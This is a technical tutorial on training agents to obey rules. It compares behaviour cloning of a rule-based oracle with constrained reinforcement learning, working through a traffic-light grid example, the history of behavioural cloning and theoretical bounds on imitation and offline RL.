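# Cloning a rule-based oracle or learning by reward: how agents learn to obey rules, and how to compare the two methods fairly

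## The task, the oracle and the two ways of learning

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train an agent, a program that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment. In behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict actions from situations, using a record of competent behaviour that pairs each situation with the action chosen in it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to improve its scores. Either method can produce an agent that does a job within rules, such as a delivery robot that stops at red lights or a controller that keeps a reactor below a set temperature.

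Sometimes a program that does the job and obeys the rules already exists. Such a program, called an oracle, returns a rule-abiding action in every state of the task, and running it yields as many demonstrations as needed. An oracle is one kind of expert, a term that covers any demonstrator, whether a program, a trained policy or a person. A policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Imitation learning is the group of methods that learn from experts. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines its aim as approximating the expert's policy from data about the expert's behaviour. Behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, uses supervised learning to train a policy on recorded pairs of state and expert action.

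### A robot, two crossings and one rule

Cloning and reinforcement learning both describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of the task, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in it.

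Researchers represent a rule as a cost $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward. The cost is positive when an action breaks the rule and zero otherwise. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent must maximise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. An agent with several rules can have several costs, each with its own limit, as defined in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

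As an example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal 50 rows straight ahead. Two roads cross the grid from side to side, at rows 18 and 37, and each has a traffic light. At every step the robot can move forward, left or right, or wait. It sees the next light from any distance, and the colour changes at random while the robot approaches. On arrival the light is red half the time, and a red light turns green after the robot has waited one step. The rule is never to enter a crossing on red. Every step earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. Entering a crossing on red has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The simulator stops any episode that reaches 60 steps.

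The oracle for this task fits in a few lines:

```
function ORACLE(state):
    step = first move on a shortest path from the robot's cell to the goal
    if step enters a crossing and that crossing's light is red:
        return wait
    return step
```

An episode under the oracle lasts 50 to 52 steps, with an average of 51. A state is rule-critical if at least one available action breaks a rule, which here means the agent is standing in front of a crossing with a red light. The oracle encounters only one such state per episode on average, and none in a quarter of episodes.

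A robot that ignores the lights and always moves forward chooses the same action as the oracle in 50 of every 51 states that the oracle visits, an agreement of 98%. But its violation rate, the share of episodes in which an agent breaks a rule, is 75%, because it runs at least one red light in three of every four episodes. Counted over rule-critical states, the rate is 100%. The robot also collects more reward than the oracle, a total of 50 per episode against an average of 49, because it never waits.

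### Never, or not too often

"Obeying the rule" can mean two different things in this formalism. A budget limits the average cost per episode to some number $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

A hard rule demands that the probability of any violation at all be zero:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[\,c(s_t,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t\,\big] = 0$$

With $d = 1$, the robot that ignores the lights is within budget, since it runs one red light per episode on average. With $d = 0.1$, a robot may still run every tenth red light it meets, and will then break the rule in roughly one episode in ten. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), discussing a reactor with a temperature limit, notes that a constrained Markov decision process with a budget gives only statistical guarantees and does not prohibit individual violations.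 *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same limitation and adds a check on each action at run time, with a threshold that depends on how much of the budget and the horizon remains.

Episodes can also vary widely around an average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right does neither. If damage must stay at or below five with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, in every episode. If damage must only average five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time, and a short calculation shows that about a third of its episodes do more than five units of damage.

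Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost budget is the wrong specification where any violation is a catastrophe. They say that thresholds such as 25, which is common in Safety Gymnasium (a suite of simulated safety tasks), mix up the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm. They instead write a hard rule as a budget of $d = 0$, so the usual optimisation methods still apply. Because costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero implies that violations have probability zero.

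A budget of allowed violations is still suitable for some rules. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases like collisions or voltage limits, and accepts soft ones where the agent can recover from a violation or where the constraint expresses a preference. Stopping at a red light should be a hard constraint, like avoiding a collision. The methods that enforce hard constraints, however, need accurate models and tend to be cautious.

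An intermediate definition limits the violation rate, which is the probability that an episode contains any violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint and list it among seven common formulations. They relate it to the budget by noting that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. For the robot that ignores the lights, the probability is 0.75 and the expected number is 1. If each violation costs 1, a reported average cost is therefore an upper bound on the violation rate but does not determine it.

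Studies also differ on when a hard rule starts to apply. Wagner and colleagues focus on the deployed policy and assume that any violations during training happen safely in simulation. In the work on planetary exploration and medical treatment that Wachi and colleagues describe, the agent must obey the rule while it is still learning. An agent that learns from nothing by trial and error cannot do this without help, because it has to run a red light to discover the penalty for running one.

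### One episode, three kinds of data

Suppose the robot follows the oracle, finds the first light red and the second green, and finishes in 51 steps. The table shows five of those steps in the form each learner needs, where s1 to s51 are the states in order.

| Step | State | Behaviour cloning | Inductive logic programming | Reinforcement learning (state, action, reward, cost, next state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
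| 1 | row 0, open cell ahead, distant light red | (s1, forward) | negative: wait(s1) | (s1, forward, −1, 0, s2) |
| 18 | row 17, crossing ahead, light red | (s18, wait) | positive: wait(s18) | (s18, wait, −1, 0, s19) |
| 19 | row 17, crossing ahead, light green | (s19, forward) | negative: wait(s19) | (s19, forward, −1, 0, s20) |
| 38 | row 36, crossing ahead, light green | (s38, forward) | negative: wait(s38) | (s38, forward, −1, 0, s39) |
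| 51 | row 49, goal ahead | (s51, forward) | negative: wait(s51) | (s51, forward, +99, 0, goal) |

For cloning, the usual learner is a neural network that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Training lowers the average surprise at the oracle's choices, a quantity with the name cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

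Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs. The formula includes neither reward nor cost, and every pair counts the same. This is awkward in the crossing task, because a network can remove most of the loss without learning anything about the traffic lights. A network that gives all four actions equal probability has a loss of 1.39. Once it has learned to give "forward" a probability of 50/51 in every state, the loss is about 0.10, so learning about the lights can lower it by at most another 0.10.

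Inductive logic programming, or ILP, is machine learning that outputs logic rules fitting given examples and background knowledge. An ILP system takes three inputs, which Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, write as background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The background knowledge holds the predicates and facts that the system receives before it learns. For the crossing it might include these:

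```
red(c1, s1).
enters(s18, c1).    red(c1, s18).
enters(s19, c1).    green(c1, s19).
```

The predicate `enters(S, C)` is true if the next step on the path from state S leads into crossing C. By the closed-world assumption, which most ILP systems share, anything that the background knowledge does not make true counts as false, so nobody has to list the states in which no crossing lies ahead. The system then looks for a rule that covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones, such as:

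```
wait(S) :- enters(S, C), red(C, S).
```

The part before the `:-` is the head, or conclusion, of the rule. The part after it is the body, a list of conditions in which the comma means "and". So the robot waits in state S if its next step enters some crossing C and the light at C is red in S. Both conditions are necessary. The shorter rule `wait(S) :- red(C, S)` would wrongly make the robot wait in s1, where the light is red but 18 rows away.

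How easily a system finds this rule depends a good deal on the people who set it up. If they supply neither `enters` nor anything from which the system could build it, the system cannot find the rule. They also choose a language bias, which limits in advance the rules the system may consider, for example by capping the number of conditions in a body. A cap of one condition would exclude the correct rule here. Some bias is unavoidable because the space of possible rules is otherwise infinite. These choices matter when researchers compare ILP with a neural-network baseline, because a network that receives only pixels has not had the same help.

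Reinforcement learning uses the transitions in the last column of the table, and it maximises total reward under the cost limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

For the crossing rule, $d$ is zero. Many papers also multiply later rewards and costs by powers of a discount factor just below 1, so that distant steps count for less, but this isn't necessary in an episode of 50 steps. Only the constraint makes the robot obey the lights. Without it, the best policy is to drive straight through, which earns 50 points rather than 49. Algorithms can enforce the constraint with, for example, penalties or a shield that blocks forbidden actions. They are either model-free, learning directly from the transitions, or model-based, first learning or receiving a model that predicts the next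 state and then using it for planning or practice.

A reinforcement learner normally produces its own transitions. It will eventually try "forward" in s18 and record a cost of 1, an entry that the oracle's log never contains. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard dataset as a set of trajectories of states, actions, rewards and costs that an earlier policy collected. If that policy was the oracle, every recorded cost is zero, and the learner cannot tell from the log that running a red light is worse than any other untried action, such as stepping left in an empty row. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this situation, with a hard rule and a dataset that has no unsafe samples, and gives the learner a description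 of the constraint alongside the data.

The cloned policy and the logic rule have a related limitation. The oracle never enters on red and never waits on green. Entering on red breaks a rule, while waiting on green only wastes a step, but the demonstrations don't show this difference. Working out from demonstrations which rules the demonstrator was obeying is a separate problem, called constraint inference.

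### Letting the oracle correct the learner

A clone trains on the states that the oracle visits, but when it runs, it visits the states that its own choices lead to. This difference is called covariate shift. In the crossing task, every demonstration runs straight up one column of the grid. If the clone steps left by mistake in row 6, it enters a column for which it has no data, and it may then make another mistake. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis name this accumulation of small errors as one of the main challenges of behaviour cloning.

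Interactive imitation addresses the cause of the problem by having the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches. DAgger (dataset aggregation), the best-known algorithm of this kind, trains a clone on the demonstrations and lets it act. It then queries the expert for the action it would have taken in each state the clone reached, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again, repeating this for several rounds. After the step to the left, DAgger queries the oracle for its action from the new cell and adds the cell and action to the dataset.

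Interactive imitation is tedious and hard for a human expert, who must name the right action while somebody else is in control. An oracle can label any state with one function call, so the usual practical objection to the method mostly disappears when the expert is a program. The method still needs an environment where the partly trained learner can act, and the learner may break the rule there, just as a reinforcement learner would.

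### Why imitate a program that already works

If the oracle can run on the robot quickly enough and with the same inputs, it makes sense to use it directly. People train a replacement when one of these conditions fails.

The most common problem with oracles is speed. The crossing oracle computes a shortest path at every step, which is easy on this grid but may be far too slow on a city map. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, algorithmic experts are often slow, use a lot of memory and are difficult to fit into real-time systems, whereas a trained network can be compact and runs in a predictable time.

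The oracle may also depend on privileged information, which it can observe and the learner cannot. In a simulator, the oracle reads the colour of the light directly from the program's memory. A real robot has to judge the colour from camera images, which fog may obscure. The learner can still train on the oracle's actions, paired with camera images instead of the true state. But if two states produce the same image and the oracle chooses "wait" in one and "forward" in the other, no policy that sees only the current image can match the oracle in both.

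An oracle is correct in every state of the task it was written for, but the task may grow to include states the oracle doesn't cover. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give an example from factory scheduling, in which Li and colleagues trained a network to imitate a heuristic that orders jobs on a row of machines. The network generalised to much larger problems than those in its training data. This is encouraging, but a poor job order only wastes time, while a robot that generalises slightly wrongly at a new kind of junction breaks the rule. In states the oracle doesn't cover, there is also nothing to check the robot against.

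We should not expect the clone to be better than the expert in any of these cases. Imitation aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour, and only certain extensions try to improve on it. A common approach is to clone first and then continue with reinforcement learning, so that trial and error starts from a reasonable policy.

### Pilots, poles and the first clones

Early behaviour clones copied human experts, and many of their builders wanted readable rules. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to Donald Michie in 1993, but the practice is decades older. Donaldson probably carried out the first such experiment in 1964, and in 1969 Chambers and Michie were the first to capture a real-time control skill as rules. Researchers turned to cloning because skilled operators can demonstrate what they do far better than they can describe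 it. Bratko tells of two students who learned to balance a simulated pole by hand and then spent about a week trying to write their skill down as a program. None of their versions worked, but one of the students later gave two recordings of his own control actions to a learning program, which produced several working controllers.

In the best-known experiment of the early 1990s, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues taught a program to fly a simulated plane (*Learning to Fly*, 1992). They altered a flight simulator to log the pilot's actions. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to a landing, and together produced about 90,000 recorded events, according to Bain and Sammut's later account, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001). The researchers cut each flight into seven stages and, for each pilot separately, used the decision-tree program C4.5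 to learn four trees per stage, one for each control. They converted the trees into if-statements and used them to fly the plane. The if-statements were situation-action rules in the strict sense. For example, one pilot's take-off rule pulled the nose up if the plane was moving and its nose was at or below a certain angle, and otherwise left the pitch alone.

The clones sometimes flew more smoothly than the pilots, because pruning the trees removed the pilots' mistakes. Researchers called this the clean-up effect, and Bratko reports that it occurred occasionally in every domain they had tried.

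The rule sets were also often too large to read. Those for the approach and landing came to 8,542 lines of C code. The controllers were fragile too. Bain and Sammut write that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the training data, since it has no representation of what its actions are meant to achieve. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko also found that learning a direct mapping from states to actions often gave brittle controllers, and proposed learning the operator's trajectory and the system's behaviour separately. Bain and Sammut split the problem into goals and effects, which cut the landing rules to 680 lines, but their new controller had not yet managed to land.

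Logic-based learners were in use by the late 1990s. Bain and Sammut describe work by Srinivasan and Camacho, who gave an inductive logic programming (ILP) system a predicate that fits a circle through three points. From flight logs, the system derived a rule linking an aircraft's roll angle to the radius of its turn. *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* tried ILP clauses as one of three ways to encode a controller. In *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, Morales and Sammut returned to the flight task with a relational representation and used human traces to find useful actions before applying reinforcement learning.

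An oracle removes some of the difficulties that these researchers faced. Bratko worried that state-action pairs miss part of the cause of a person's action, which also depends on recent history and on a goal that exists only in the person's head. The crossing oracle's action depends only on the state. The oracle also makes no slips, so its clone has no errors to remove. The clone is still fragile, because the demonstrations leave out some states, and a flawless demonstrator leaves out more of them than a clumsy one.

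## What theory proves about cloning and about learning by reward

A clone can match the oracle at almost every step and still break the rule in most episodes. Imitation learning theory relates the error per step to the failures per episode, and gives a number of demonstrations that is enough to keep failures rare. Most of its theorems measure failure as lost reward, so they must be restated slightly to apply to rules.

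### How one slip can cost an episode

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of steps at which the clone $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ choose different actions while the expert is in control:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}\big[\hat\pi(s_h) \neq \pi^*(s_h)\big]$$

If the clone and the expert start in the same state and meet the same random events, they move together until they first disagree. The chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. After that the clone may be in states that no demonstration covers, so the cautious assumption is that it loses all the reward it could have lost. Write $R$ for the range of the total reward and $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy. Then

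$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le R\,H\,\varepsilon$$

If every step can earn one point, $R = H$ and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a problem with only three states can reach this bound, as restated by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

For example, an agent might cross a narrow walkway where each step earns a point and a wrong step drops it into a pit with no way out. A clone that errs once in 10,000 steps loses about half a point on average in a 100-step episode and about 48 points in a 1,000-step episode. The loss grows nearly a hundredfold when the episode is ten times as long.

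More demonstrations lower $\varepsilon$. Suppose the learner picks from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and trains on $n$ episodes. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\varepsilon$ is at most about $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Longer episodes don't improve this bound in general, because the steps within an episode depend on one another. For example, the robot learns nothing about red lights from forty extra open rows. Combining the two results gives a loss of about $RH\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, so with $R = H$ the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows as $H^2$.

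### Mistakes that the learner can undo

Interactive imitation does better on some tasks, and the reason is that many mistakes are cheap if the learner knows how to recover. Let $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert from then on. The recoverability parameter is the most that a single wrong action can cost:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\ \big[\,Q_h^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\big]_+$$

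The subscript plus sign means negative values count as zero. For DAgger, the loss is at most about $\mu H \ln|\Pi|/n$, with $\mu$ in place of $R$. In the crossing task, a step to the left in an open row loses the robot two points, one for the step and one for the step back. The total reward ranges over 110 points, from −60 for a robot that never arrives to 50 for one that drives straight through. If we ignore the last steps before the cutoff, when any detour makes the robot miss the goal, $\mu$ is 2 and the DAgger bound is 55 times smaller than the cloning bound.

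This advantage disappears for a hard rule. The rule fits the same formula if each episode scores 1 when it contains no violation and 0 otherwise, so that $R = 1$. Driving through a red light instead of waiting lowers the score from 1 to 0, and perfect behaviour afterwards cannot restore it. Therefore $\mu = 1 = R$, and the DAgger bound is the same as the classical cloning bound.

If the rule is a budget and the score counts violations, running one red light adds one to the count and the oracle's behaviour afterwards adds nothing. On a route with 100 crossings, $R$ is 100 while $\mu$ is still 1, so theory does favour DAgger here.

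The parameter $\mu$ is a coarse measure because it is a worst case over all states. A mistake often comes several steps before the violation. A car that approaches a red light too fast has not yet broken the rule and can still brake, but an oracle that always slows down in time never demonstrates emergency braking. DAgger would collect the label for emergency braking as soon as the learner approached too fast, so DAgger may well prevent violations in practice, even on a task where $\mu$ equals $R$.

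### With log loss the horizon drops out

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap in these bounds between cloning and interactive imitation on long tasks came from the analysis. They studied cloning with the log loss, the cross-entropy that most practitioners already use, and compared whole episodes instead of single steps, as earlier proofs had done. For years, the bounds had usually been taken to mean that cloning is fundamentally worse on such tasks.

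Their measure of distance between two policies is the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes they produce. For a countable set of possible episodes $\tau$ it is

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

The distance is 0 if the two policies produce the same episodes with the same probabilities and 2 if they never produce the same episode. Minimising the log loss amounts to finding the policy under which the recorded episodes are most likely, since the environment's own probabilities are the same for every policy. Standard statistics then give $D^2 \le 2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most $4R\,D^2$, and so

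$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $H$ no longer appears in the bound because the proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree anywhere in an episode. This probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because their episodes are identical up to the first disagreement. The change from the expert's states to the clone's therefore doesn't add the factor of $H$ that it seemed to add.

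The result depends on how the learner represents its policy. If a network uses the same weights at every step, the size of $\Pi$ need not grow with the horizon. A learner with a separate policy $\pi_h$ for each step has to learn $H$ policies, so the loss again depends on the horizon. The table gives the loss for a deterministic expert, up to constant factors.

| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
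|---|---|---|
| Sparse (total range $R$ is fixed) | $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\ln(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |
| Dense (up to one point per step, $R=H$) | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\ln(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |

With shared parameters and dense reward, no algorithm can do better in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times $H/n$, even though $\mu = 1$.

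Interaction can still help on particular problems. In another of their constructions, one state that the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert follows. Cloning and DAgger both fail to use this state, while a learner that goes there on purpose identifies the expert's policy after a few episodes. If the expert is a program, the learner doesn't have to reach such a state, because someone can construct one, such as a state with a red light directly ahead, and call the oracle on it.

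Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on two standard tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the agent shoots at enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 and rescaled the rewards to keep the total comparable. In both tasks, the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning that always chose its most likely or average action. The clone had the same architecture but started from random weights, so it was certain to be able to represent the expert's policy. As the horizon grew, the loss hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider.

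Two other tasks in the same study look more like rule-following, and results on both worsened as the horizon grew. In the first, the agent had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The loss rose with the length of the string. In the second, the agent steered a car through a grid of obstacles, where one collision ended the attempt, and performance fell slightly as the course grew longer. This does not contradict the theorem, because longer strings also require a more complex expert, and measurements showed that the expert network's weights increased in size. But it suggests that "independent of the horizon" is a poor description of rules whose difficulty grows with the length of the episode.

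### A bound on the violation rate

For a hard rule, we can prove a stronger and simpler statement from first principles. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of deterministic policies that includes the oracle, and assume the oracle never breaks the rule. Suppose we record $n$ independent episodes of the oracle. We call any policy in $\Pi$ that agrees with the oracle at every recorded step a consistent clone.

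Take a policy $\pi$ that disagrees with the oracle somewhere in more than a fraction $\beta$ of the oracle's episodes. The chance that none of the $n$ recorded episodes contains a disagreement is at most $(1-\beta)^n \le e^{-n\beta}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-n\beta}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\beta$ gives $\beta = \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. A consistent clone copies the oracle exactly until their first disagreement, and the oracle never violates, so the clone cannot violate before that point. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

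$$\text{violation rate} \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 1\%$, about 1,850 episodes guarantee a violation rate below 1%, whether an episode has 50 steps or 5,000. Foster and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward, where the bound is also multiplied by $R$.

The bound holds whether or not the clone has learned the rule itself. It counts every disagreement with the oracle as a possible violation, even a harmless step to the left, so the true violation rate may be much lower. It also depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail in an ordinary project.

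The first is that the set $\Pi$ contains the oracle. If an inductive logic programming system has no predicate for an upcoming crossing, or a network sees only the current camera image while the oracle reads the true state, $\Pi$ may contain no clone consistent with the oracle. When even the best available policy has an error of $\varepsilon_0$ per step, the classical loss of up to $RH\varepsilon_0$ applies again, and no amount of data removes it. When the expert observes more than the learner, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a condition on the causal diagram for when cloning can still match the expert's performance.

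The size of $\Pi$ is also a practical problem. A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{320{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula would require about 22 million episodes to guarantee a violation rate of at most 1%. Networks usually learn from far fewer, and we can't explain why by counting their settings. A system that searches a short list of logic rules gets a much more useful guarantee.

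The recorded episodes must be independent and come from the conditions in which the clone will work. A single recording of a million steps counts as one episode. Suppose that lights in the simulator are red on arrival only once in a thousand times. Then 100 demonstrations have an 82% chance of containing no red light, in which case a robot that never waits is a consistent clone. The bound correctly guarantees few violations in that simulator, but it does not apply to a real road where half the lights are red.

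Two assumptions are easy to relax. If the oracle itself violates in a fraction $v$ of episodes, the clone's bound rises by $v$. If the oracle chooses at random between equally good safe actions, exact agreement is no longer possible, but the Hellinger distance solves the problem. Let $V$ be the set of episodes that contain a violation. The oracle gives every episode in $V$ a probability of zero, so

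$$P_{\hat\pi}(V) = \sum_{\tau\in V}\Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-0\Big)^2 \le D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The violation rate of a clone that minimises the log loss thus still falls as $1/n$, even when the oracle is random. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap between the clone's reward and a random oracle's can fall more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In this sense, obeying a random oracle's rule is easier than matching its score.

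### Agreement on 98% of steps

The remaining assumption, that the clone makes no errors on the recorded steps, is the easiest to overlook. The robot that ignores the lights shows the danger, since its violation rate is 75% even though its agreement is 98%.

The classical argument explains why 98% agreement with the oracle doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys the rule. With an error of 1/51 per step and an average of 51 steps, the robot disagrees with the oracle once per episode on average, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 100%. To guarantee a rate below 1% from agreement alone, the agreement would have to exceed 99.98%. On a longer road, with the goal 500 rows away and still two lights, the same robot would agree with the oracle on 99.8% of steps and break the rule just as often.

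Ten demonstrations are almost certainly enough to rule out this policy if the learner must match every recorded step. A quarter of the oracle's episodes contain no red light, so the chance that ten in a row contain none is about one in a million. But a learner that only has to reach a low average error may keep the policy, for example because training stopped early or because the open rows far outnumber the red lights.

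The log loss doesn't solve this by itself. Foster and colleagues show that the horizon-free bound still holds when training is imperfect, with an extra term of $R$ times the excess loss, but that excess is summed over the whole episode. A network that has learned nothing about the lights has a loss of about 0.10 per step. This looks small on a training curve, but it adds up to 4.9 over an episode, which is useless as a bound on a violation rate because the rate cannot exceed 1.

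### What rewards add to a fixed dataset

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner that uses the rewards in a log does better than a clone with the same amount of data. They assumed a finite set $S$ of states, a dataset of $N$ transitions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. The effective horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

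The quality of the data enters through a coverage coefficient $C^*$. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of that pair in the dataset (a different quantity from the recoverability parameter). Then $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$d^*(s,a) \le C^*\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

Data from the best policy have $C^* = 1$. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations start in the right-hand column of the grid, but the deployed robot starts there half the time. States in that column then appear in the data a fifth as often as they would under the best policy in deployment, so $C^*$ is 5. If no demonstration starts there, no finite $C^*$ exists.

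The reward-based method in the analysis is conservative offline reinforcement learning. It estimates the value of each action from the data and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for actions with fewer samples. It then chooses the action with the highest remaining value. Up to constants and logarithms, the two losses are at most

$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

$$\text{conservative offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

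The term $(C^*-1)H/2$ does not shrink as the dataset grows, because a clone of a flawed demonstrator reproduces the flaws however many recordings it has. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning go to zero. The cloning bound can be too high, though. In the example with two columns, every recorded action is correct, so a clone with enough data from both columns would match the oracle even though $C^*$ is 5.

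The factor $H$ appears in these formulas but not in the horizon-free result mostly because Kumar and colleagues count transitions, while Foster and colleagues count episodes. Since $n$ episodes contain about $nH$ transitions, $|S|H/N$ is roughly $|S|/n$.

When all the data comes from the oracle ($C^* = 1$), learning by reward has, in theory, no advantage over cloning. Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline learner then loses at least about $|S|H/N$ on some problem, and cloning already achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes from states missing from the data, where a reward-based learner has no information either. They also name three conditions that can give offline reinforcement learning the further advantage it needs.

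Of the theorems' conditions, sparse reward is the easiest for a rule-bound task to meet, because an episode that counts as a success or a failure has a total reward of 0 or 1. This assumption improves both bounds by a factor of $H$, so it does not by itself favour learning by reward over cloning.

Another condition is that few states are critical. A state is non-critical if many of its actions are nearly as good as the best one and clearly better than the rest. When the agent spends at most about $1/H$ of its time in critical states, offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as cloning, up to constants. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to find any good action in the non-critical states, while the clone is trained to reproduce the exact choices in the data. The crossing task seems to meet this condition, since the oracle encounters one red light per episode on average.

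The theorem is of little help with the rule. Its proof requires the data to include every action at every state a minimum number of times, but an oracle never enters on red, so its log has no examples of that action. The two methods also perform equally well at the critical states, so the advantage comes entirely from the non-critical ones. For the robot, this would mean a better choice of route across the open rows but no better behaviour at the lights. Some rule-bound tasks don't meet the condition at all. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a walk along a cliff, where a single wrong action at any point is fatal. Keeping a reactor near its temperature limit for a whole shift is similar.

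A conservative learner trained on the oracle's log would probably act like a clone and still stop at the red light, because its training heavily penalizes every action that has no sample in that situation.

Noisy data can change this. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the log contains mistakes, their consequences and sometimes a recovery, and the learner can use the rewards to learn which actions to avoid. Kumar and colleagues show that when noisy data still covers the states and actions of the best policy well, the bound on the loss of offline reinforcement learning grows only as $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning on the same amount of clean expert data grows as $H$. This comparison describes a trend more than a guarantee, because at the setting that yields $\sqrt{H}$ the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss under their assumptions. In their experiments, which include robot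 manipulation and Atari games, offline reinforcement learning on noisy data clearly outperformed cloning.

Noisy data helps an agent learn a rule only if it includes violations and their penalties. In a simulator, this is easy to arrange by replacing some of the oracle's actions with random ones. Where a violation does real damage, nobody can collect such data responsibly.

A reinforcement learner runs its own trials, so its experience includes mistakes without anyone having to add them, but it also has to discover the task. A robot that chooses among its four actions at random reaches the goal within 60 steps in fewer than one in $10^{20}$ episodes, because it needs 50 forward moves. It reaches the first road in more than a fifth of its episodes, and sometimes the light there is red. It therefore collects penalties long before it finds any reward for arriving, and has reason to stay away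 from the road. A bonus for each row of progress would fix this but require more design work. Foster and colleagues count not having to explore among the main reasons to prefer imitation.

### Noisy experts and continuous actions

Noise that helps a reward-based learner can make cloning fail. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert that follows a good policy but at each step, with probability $\eta$, takes its action from a noise distribution. They prove that once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/H$, where $H$ is the horizon, learning the clean policy from recordings alone requires a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with $H$. The share of recordings with no noisy actions is $(1-\eta)^H$. With $H = 50$, this is 36% for $\eta = 2\%$ and 0.5% for $\eta = 10\%$.

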